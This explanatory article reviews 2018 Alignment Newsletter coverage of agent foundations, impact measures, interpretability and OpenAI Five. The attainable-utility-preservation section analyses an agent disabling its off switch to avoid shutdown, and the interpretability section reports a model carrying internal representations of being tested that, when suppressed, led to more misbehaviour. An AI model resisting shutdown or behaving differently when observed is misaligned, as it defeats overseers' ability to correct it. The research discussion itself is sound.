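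Shared randomness nearly removes the problem. With payoffs of exactly 1 and 1, players who flip separate coins earn 0.5 on average, while players who both follow one coin earn 1. When the readings are noisy, both players see the same random number after *u* is set, and each compares it with a threshold that rises gradually with their own reading. Their thresholds are almost equal, so the random number rarely falls between them. As the noise shrinks, their payoff can get as close as they like to the best possible without reaching it.

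Several readers asked why the players couldn't agree on a number in advance. They could if they knew roughly how *u* was chosen, but any fixed number fails for some *u*, and Taylor wanted a guarantee for every *u*. Shah called it a "cool result" and declined to guess what it meant for alignment.

Issue #22 summarised a post by Daniel Filan, a doctoral student at CHAI, on how to define an optimiser, which developers need to know if they want to detect a dangerous one before running it. A common suggestion was anything that makes some quantity higher than it would otherwise be, but Filan pointed out that this would make a bottle cap an optimiser for keeping water in a bottle. You might exclude bottle caps because they have a simpler description, but that wouldn't exclude livers. A liver is complicated, and its owner's bank balance would stop growing without it, yet nobody thinks livers optimise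 for money.

Shah preferred to treat "optimiser" as a way of predicting behaviour. A bottle cap lying on a table doesn't seek out water to contain, so calling it an optimiser leads to bad predictions in new situations. This criterion excludes the bottle cap, but developers would still have to predict a program's behaviour from its internals, which was the hard part of Filan's question.

### The Embedded Agency sequence

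In standard theories of rational action, an agent stands outside its environment, much as a player sits outside a video game. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it belongs to, can't model all of it, and consists of parts that other things can change. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the resulting problems into four clusters:

| Cluster | Problem | Related work from the summer |
|---|---|---|
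| Decision theory | How can an agent consider actions it won't take? | Garrabrant on probability; Mennen on wishful thinking |
| Embedded world-models | How can it model a world that is larger than itself and contains it? | Kosoy's agenda; Demski on belief and value |
| Robust delegation | How can it hand its goals to a more capable successor? | *Optimization Amplifies*; Zhu on zero-shot reasoning |
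| Subsystem alignment | How can it keep its own parts from working against it? | Filan on optimisers |

Demski and Garrabrant linked to *Optimization Amplifies* from the sequence, and Shah used its title when he summarised their post on robust delegation. The other pairings are based only on subject matter, and some are loose. Taylor's result fits none of the clusters well, because it uses the standard setup in which players are separate from the world. She saw such games as the first of three steps, with embedded agents in the third.

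The best-known puzzle in the decision-theory posts is a choice between $5 and $10. Suppose an agent proves that it will take the $5. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is always true, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true. The agent therefore takes the $5, which makes its proof correct. Using probabilities doesn't help, because the agent would have to work out what follows from an event with probability zero. If its designers force it to try each action occasionally, it learns what happens when it acts by accident, which may differ from what happens when it acts on purpose.

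Some of MIRI's summer fellows had written about the same problem in July. One suggested that an agent would reason better if it stayed uncertain about its own choice. Another argued that people imagine an alternative by supposing the change and working out what follows, without asking what could have caused it. Shah thought both points were right, though he said the first was outside his area. Other fellows' posts were closer to subsystem alignment. One argued that an image classifier is unlikely to develop misaligned parts, because it doesn't need to remember anything between pictures.

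A fellow's post on Pascal's mugging indirectly led Shah to change his mind. In the puzzle, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. However little you believe him, the reward may be large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. In #15 Shah favoured refusing, because paying would leave an agent open to endless exploitation. Mennen then sent him counterarguments, and in #16 Shah dropped that answer and concluded, with a shrug, that the tiny chance of the reward might be worth more than the agent would lose even to constant exploitation.

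Kosoy's agenda is more closely linked to world-models than the table suggests. An agent's hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent, but a world that contains the agent has to be more complicated than it. Kosoy proposed "incomplete models", which describe only some features of the world, with the agent preparing for the worst case in the rest. Demski and Garrabrant described much the same difficulty as a lack of a "grain of truth", meaning that the real world isn't among the possibilities the agent can consider. Demski's graph is also relevant. He later said its main practical point was that an agent can value the events in front of it without a utility function that ranks complete descriptions of the world.

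Shah strongly recommended the opening post of the sequence. He was pessimistic about finding one correct way to reason about counterfactuals, because people constantly disagree about them, for example about whether public opinion would have changed first if a country legalised drugs. He was more worried about the grain-of-truth problem, because machine-learning systems with the wrong set of hypotheses can fail badly and he could see no approximate fix.

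### Is there a precise theory of rationality?

In September, Richard Ngo, who had just begun writing summaries for the newsletter, questioned agent foundations as a whole. His reason was that he doubted "realism about rationality", his name for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, while fitness, though a useful idea, depends on a great many details about an animal and its surroundings. Ngo argued that people who think intelligence is like momentum are more likely to expect an ideal decision theory and to see contradictory preferences as a serious fault.

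Shah highlighted the post in #25 and wrote that it explained many disagreements he'd had. He distinguished the claim that there is a simple correct method of reasoning for an agent with unlimited computing power from the claim that there is one for an agent with limited computing power. He guessed that most realists believed only the first. He also worried about who chooses to work on AI risk. Many people, himself included, had come to it through utilitarian arguments about the vast number of lives the future might hold, and those arguments already treat preferences as precise. If no correct theory existed, people who suspected this might never join the field, and those who did join might not notice.

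The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* traces the long argument that followed. Shah argued from three premises: imprecise theories are a poor basis for building things several levels of abstraction above them, real AI systems are several levels above any theory of embedded rationality, and such theories will always be imprecise. Demski appeared to reject the last premise. He thought learning to build an agent from the ground up would also help people predict, at least roughly, what other AI systems would do.

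According to the same page, Ngo doubted that a precise theory exists, while Shah mostly doubted that it would help. Shah's objection is harder to answer because developers train today's AI systems without designing their reasoning, so even a perfect theory of how to build an agent might reveal little about what a trained model is doing. MIRI replied that better basic understanding would help with many problems at once, as probability theory helps people understand machine learning even when they don't derive their methods from it.

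In 2024, MIRI turned from this work to policy and public communication, and its agent-foundations team left to continue independently. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a proposed method for learning a user's values based on "infra-Bayesianism", which resembles her earlier incomplete models in having an agent work with sets of probabilities. She also wrote a master's thesis on regret in this framework and lectured on the agenda to trainee researchers in 2024.

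Researchers still disagree about what kind of subject agent foundations is. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* contrasts it with science, which tries to explain observations, and with mathematics, where theorems don't have to describe anything real. Dovetail, a newer research group, uses foundational mathematics to study the nature of AI agents. One researcher in the field wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and rejected the idea that the goal is a theory of idealised superintelligence.

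## What other safety research did it cover, and how has that work fared?

Besides amplification and agent foundations, Shah covered several attempts to stop AI systems from causing damage that their designers forgot to forbid, and early proposals for looking inside trained models. He also often considered what news about AI's abilities meant for safety.

### Avoiding side effects

A reward function usually covers only a few of the things people care about. If it rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, the robot has no reason to go around a vase in its path. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers looked for an impact measure, a general penalty for changing the world more than the task requires. Others looked for ways to find out which changes matter with little effort.

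Shun Zhang and colleagues did the latter in a paper that Shah summarised in #13. They described the robot's world as a set of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Each feature is locked (the robot must not change it), free, or unknown. If none are unknown, the problem is easy, because standard planning software can rule out every move that would change a locked feature and find the best remaining plan. But labelling every feature in advance is tedious, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask its operator about unknown features, and designed algorithms to keep the number of questions small. For example, a robot that can reach its goal either by crossing the carpet or by moving a box may need to ask about the carpet and the box, but not about the curtains.

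Shah thought this was a good first step. He had worried that an earlier proposal, which gave the agent a fixed "whitelist" of allowed changes, would be too restrictive for the agent to do anything. An agent that can ask questions avoids that problem, but it may need far too many answers before it can start work, and the paper's small gridworlds were too simple to test this. A person also had to choose the features and supply a model of how actions affect them. If the method were extended to a world with other people, the agent might become "clingy" and try to stop them from changing a locked feature.

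Alex Turner, who had proposed the whitelist, had also been struggling with clinginess. An agent penalized for every change in the world has a reason to stop people from changing things, but an agent penalized only for its own changes has a reason to get people to make changes for it. Turner's posts on the subject won the $2,500 second prize in the contest that Kosoy won.

In #23 Shah highlighted Turner's list of properties that a good impact measure should have. Turner wanted a second line of defence in case developers failed to give an AI the right values, so the measure couldn't depend on knowing those values. It also had to work for any goal, any environment, and any way of representing the environment. Shah agreed with the list but wanted to add that the measure alone should rule out every scenario in which humanity dies out, while still allowing most of what people use AI for today.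 He doubted that a value-neutral measure could do both. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, but a value-neutral measure would rate it the same in that world as in ours.

The AlphaGo example shows that a neutral measure can't forbid everything people might hate. It is less relevant to extinction, which would be bad under almost any set of human values. Turner's next proposal relied on a similar idea, that taking over the world would help an agent achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

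### Turner's penalty

Turner defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Shah highlighted the proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in #25. Before an agent acts, it asks how well it could do at each of many goals if it did nothing now, and how well it could do after the action. In simplified form, the penalty for an action *a* is

Penalty(*a*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*u*)) × | Q*ᵤ*(nothing) − Q*ᵤ*(*a*) |

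The sum runs over every computable utility function *u* with scores between 0 and 1. Q*ᵤ* is the best score the agent could expect on *u* from then on, and ℓ(*u*) is the length of *u*'s description, so simpler goals count for more. The other goals are included to measure how much the action changes what is possible, and the penalty does not target the agent's actual goal.

Suppose there are only two side goals, each with a weight of 1. An action raises the attainable value of one from 5 to 5.2 and lowers the other from 3 to 1. The changes are 0.2 and 2, so the penalty is 2.2. (Turner's scores stay between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is the same.) The formula ignores the direction of each change, so a gain can't cancel a loss. Gains are penalized too because an agent that becomes better at achieving nearly everything is gaining power, which Turner most wanted to prevent.

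To decide how much impact to allow, Turner imagined a machine that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent presses a button. The penalty for pressing the button is one unit of impact, and designers give the agent a budget of *N* units. The agent then maximises its utility minus the sum of its penalties, each divided by *N* times the unit.

In one of his examples, an agent wants to paint a square by knocking over a bucket. It could also walk into a closet through a one-way door. There are four goals with equal weights (paint, no paint, in the closet, not in the closet), the budget is 1, and the unit is 0.5:

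| First action | Score on own goal | Penalty | Penalty ÷ 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enter the closet | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

Spilling the paint ruins one of the four goals. Entering the closet ruins two, because the agent can no longer paint or get out. So the agent spills the paint and then stops.

The measure can deter an agent from disabling its off switch, without Turner having to tell the agent that off switches are special. An agent that is switched off scores zero on every goal. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that a person is about to switch it off. Disabling the switch would then raise its prospects on every goal, which gives a penalty of 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling. Since its own goal is worth at most 1, disabling the switch is never worthwhile.

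He tested AUP in a set of gridworlds where an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, breaking a vase or running over a dog. A version that planned ahead with a simulator did well, while one that learned by trial and error had trouble with the dog and the off switch. Shah wasn't surprised by the successes, except the one with the off switch. The side goals in these tests were the possible board states, so AUP was nearly the same as relative reachability, an earlier DeepMind measure that penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach states. One reader replied that AUP handled the off switch only because it penalised gains as well as losses, and that relative reachability could do the same with a small change.

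That change has a drawback. Another commenter pointed out that the off switch in the gridworld could just as well be an ordinary obstacle that the agent should remove. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends on what the agent can do afterwards, not on who put the obstacle there.

### Could such an agent do anything useful?

Shah called AUP quite a big improvement, but his main criticism was that the agent might never do anything. The off switch makes this worse, because if every action except making paperclips leaves people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, the penalty on every such action may be too high for the agent to take it. In a comment to Turner, he observed that a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy all but one of the properties on Turner's list, even though the agent would do nothing. He thought it was hard for a measure to be objective,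 prevent every catastrophe, and leave the AI useful, and he still said so in March 2019.

Turner had proved that an agent can't change its prospects for its own goal without changing them for some other goal, so it can't avoid the penalty altogether. One commenter found the proof unclear and gave a simpler one, using a goal that scores 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem still holds, but in this form it isn't reassuring, because such a goal exists for harmless actions too and may have a tiny weight in the penalty. For the method to work, it must penalize dangerous actions much more than useful ones.

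In 2019 Habryka doubted that impact measures would lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and Turner asked people to explain their pessimism. Several replied that almost everything a computer does changes the world enormously, if you count the positions of air molecules. Taking a different route to work may eventually change which people are born. Designers could tell the agent to ignore effects it can't easily predict, but then it might have a reason to cause those effects deliberately. If designers have to tell the agent which differences matter to people, they are already teaching it some human values. One researcher thought this was acceptable, since picking a reasonable set of side goals should be easier than learning human values in full, and suggested trying the method on something bigger than a gridworld, such as Atari games.

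In 2020 Turner and two colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a larger and more complicated family of grid-based games. With a single randomly generated side goal, the agent still completed its tasks and caused fewer side effects. This is evidence against the worry that the penalty always leads to paralysis. But SafeLife has no people who might switch the agent off, so the experiment didn't test the version of the worry Shah had described.

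Turner later thought he had explained the idea badly. In a review of his post, he suggested penalising an agent for becoming more able to achieve its *own* goal, which needs no list of side goals. He then added a warning to the top of the post that it treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. He now considers this a serious misconception, because rewards during training strengthen some patterns of behaviour and weaken others, and the trained system need not have reward as its goal.

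This matters for AUP because Turner's results about the off switch apply to an agent that calculates the penalty for each plan and picks the plan with the best total. If developers instead subtract the penalty from the reward while training a neural network, the network may learn cautious habits, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will keep them in a new situation. Shah's doubts about explicit utility maximisers had suggested a similar conclusion.

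### Looking inside models

In #15 Shah summarised Daniel Filan's proposal to turn a trained neural network, or parts of it, into computer code or something close to it, which developers could read like any other program. They could then find and fix undesirable properties without first running the system in a test environment it couldn't escape. Impact measures, by contrast, are meant to make an AI safe even if nobody understands it. Shah said he would be really excited to see good work on Filan's proposal.

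A paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues, covered in #16, showed that explaining a model to outsiders can let them copy it. Many explanations use gradients, which show how much the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Suppose a bank scores applicants as 3 × income + 2 × savings − debt. The gradient is (3, 2, −1), so a single explanation reveals the whole formula except for any constant. Milli and colleagues proved that a small number of gradients will very likely also suffice to reconstruct a two-layer network, and their experiments showed that people could copy more complicated models in a similar way.

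Shah suggested adding random noise to the explanations, though he suspected that a copy trained on noisy explanations would be about as good as the noisy original. In #23 he reported a correction from Milli. Her experiments had included SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and the model could still be reconstructed. So noise might help even less than he had thought. He said he didn't really understand SmoothGrad and didn't know what to conclude.

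The copied model is no easier to understand than the original. Even a thief with all the weights couldn't read them, because the developers can't either. The leak is therefore a problem for trade secrets, but it doesn't count against Filan's plan.

In August, Shah also highlighted two papers on proving properties of neural networks. In one, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and proved that no attacker could push its error rate above 35% by changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range. The method in the other paper worked for deeper networks but proved nothing useful about changes even half that large. Shah welcomed both papers but thought the harder problem in the long run was deciding what to prove, since nobody could write down "won't cause a catastrophe" in a form that a proof could use.

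Filan's approach has since become a large field, mechanistic interpretability. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, the output changed to Sacramento. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals before releasing it and found representations related to being tested. When researchers suppressed these, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is close to what Filan hoped for, because the developers learned something worrying that they could have missed by watching the model's behaviour, though these methods are still far from turning a model into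 a readable program.

### OpenAI Five

Issue #13 led with OpenAI Five, a team of five networks that played Dota 2 and had started to beat amateurs. It was not a safety project. The networks learned almost entirely by playing against themselves, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. People contributed some tricks for exploring the game and a "shaped" reward, which gave points for progress during a match as well as for winning it.

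The training used 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processors, and the networks played 900 years of Dota a day. An outsider estimated the cost at $2,500 an hour, so Shah thought the total was probably in the millions of dollars.

He was particularly surprised that OpenAI hadn't needed a fundamentally new method for long-term planning. A match of Dota takes tens of thousands of steps, compared with hundreds of moves in Go, and players can't see the whole map. When a reader asked what the experts had got wrong, he offered several guesses. Dota might have few enough realistic strategies for the networks to memorise them during a huge training run. Reinforcement learning might be able to produce something like logical reasoning, though he wouldn't bet on it. Or the networks might still have been poor planners and won because they controlled their characters so precisely.

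A public match on 5 August gave some support to the last guess. OpenAI Five won two games against strong human players, then lost a third in which people had deliberately given it a bad team of characters. Shah noticed that it reacted instantly when an opponent came within range, and that all five networks attacked together. But when one opponent turned invisible by standing still, the networks chasing him left, although any human would have attacked the whole area. Blitz, one of the human players, thought the networks' quick reactions had hardly mattered and that his team had lost on strategy. Shah had been 80% confident that professionals would beat OpenAI Five if they could hand over control to it during fights, and Blitz's view led him to lower that to 70%.

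Later that month, OpenAI Five lost two games to top players at The International, Dota's main championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. The opponents were much better than those at the earlier match, and a third party had chosen the characters. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions two games to none, though with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI attributed the improvement mostly to eight times as much training. So Shah had been right to take the lack of a new method seriously, although the result doesn't settle how much the networks planned.

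The detail most relevant to safety was that the networks learned to beat people despite a serious bug. Shah called this "Not encouraging for safety," but in the same issue he used it to answer Zhu's worry about self-improving AI. Both readings can be right. It is reassuring that the bug didn't give the networks an alien new goal, but worrying that they performed well anyway, because developers often notice mistakes when a system performs badly.

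Shah would have been more excited by a system that first learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, because many real tasks have plenty of human examples but no simulator. But he thought relying on human data was unlikely to lead to general intelligence. Developers of language models later took a similar approach, training them on human writing and then using reinforcement learning, and the resulting models have been far more general than any Dota-playing AI.

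In August Shah highlighted Dactyl, an OpenAI robot hand that showed simulators could be useful outside games. It learned to turn a block in its fingers by training entirely in simulation, with the same general method as OpenAI Five. The researchers randomly varied things they were unsure of, such as friction, so that the real world would be just one more variation. Shah found this exciting but wished the researchers had reported how much worse the real hand did than the simulated one.

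### Dafoe's governance agenda

In #22 Shah highlighted a long research agenda by Allan Dafoe, who led the Governance of AI Program at Oxford. Dafoe divided the subject into the technical landscape (what AI will be able to do, and when), the politics of AI among companies and countries, and the institutions people should ultimately want. Shah didn't try to summarise the agenda, but he highly recommended it even to people who planned to do only technical work. The programme later became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind.
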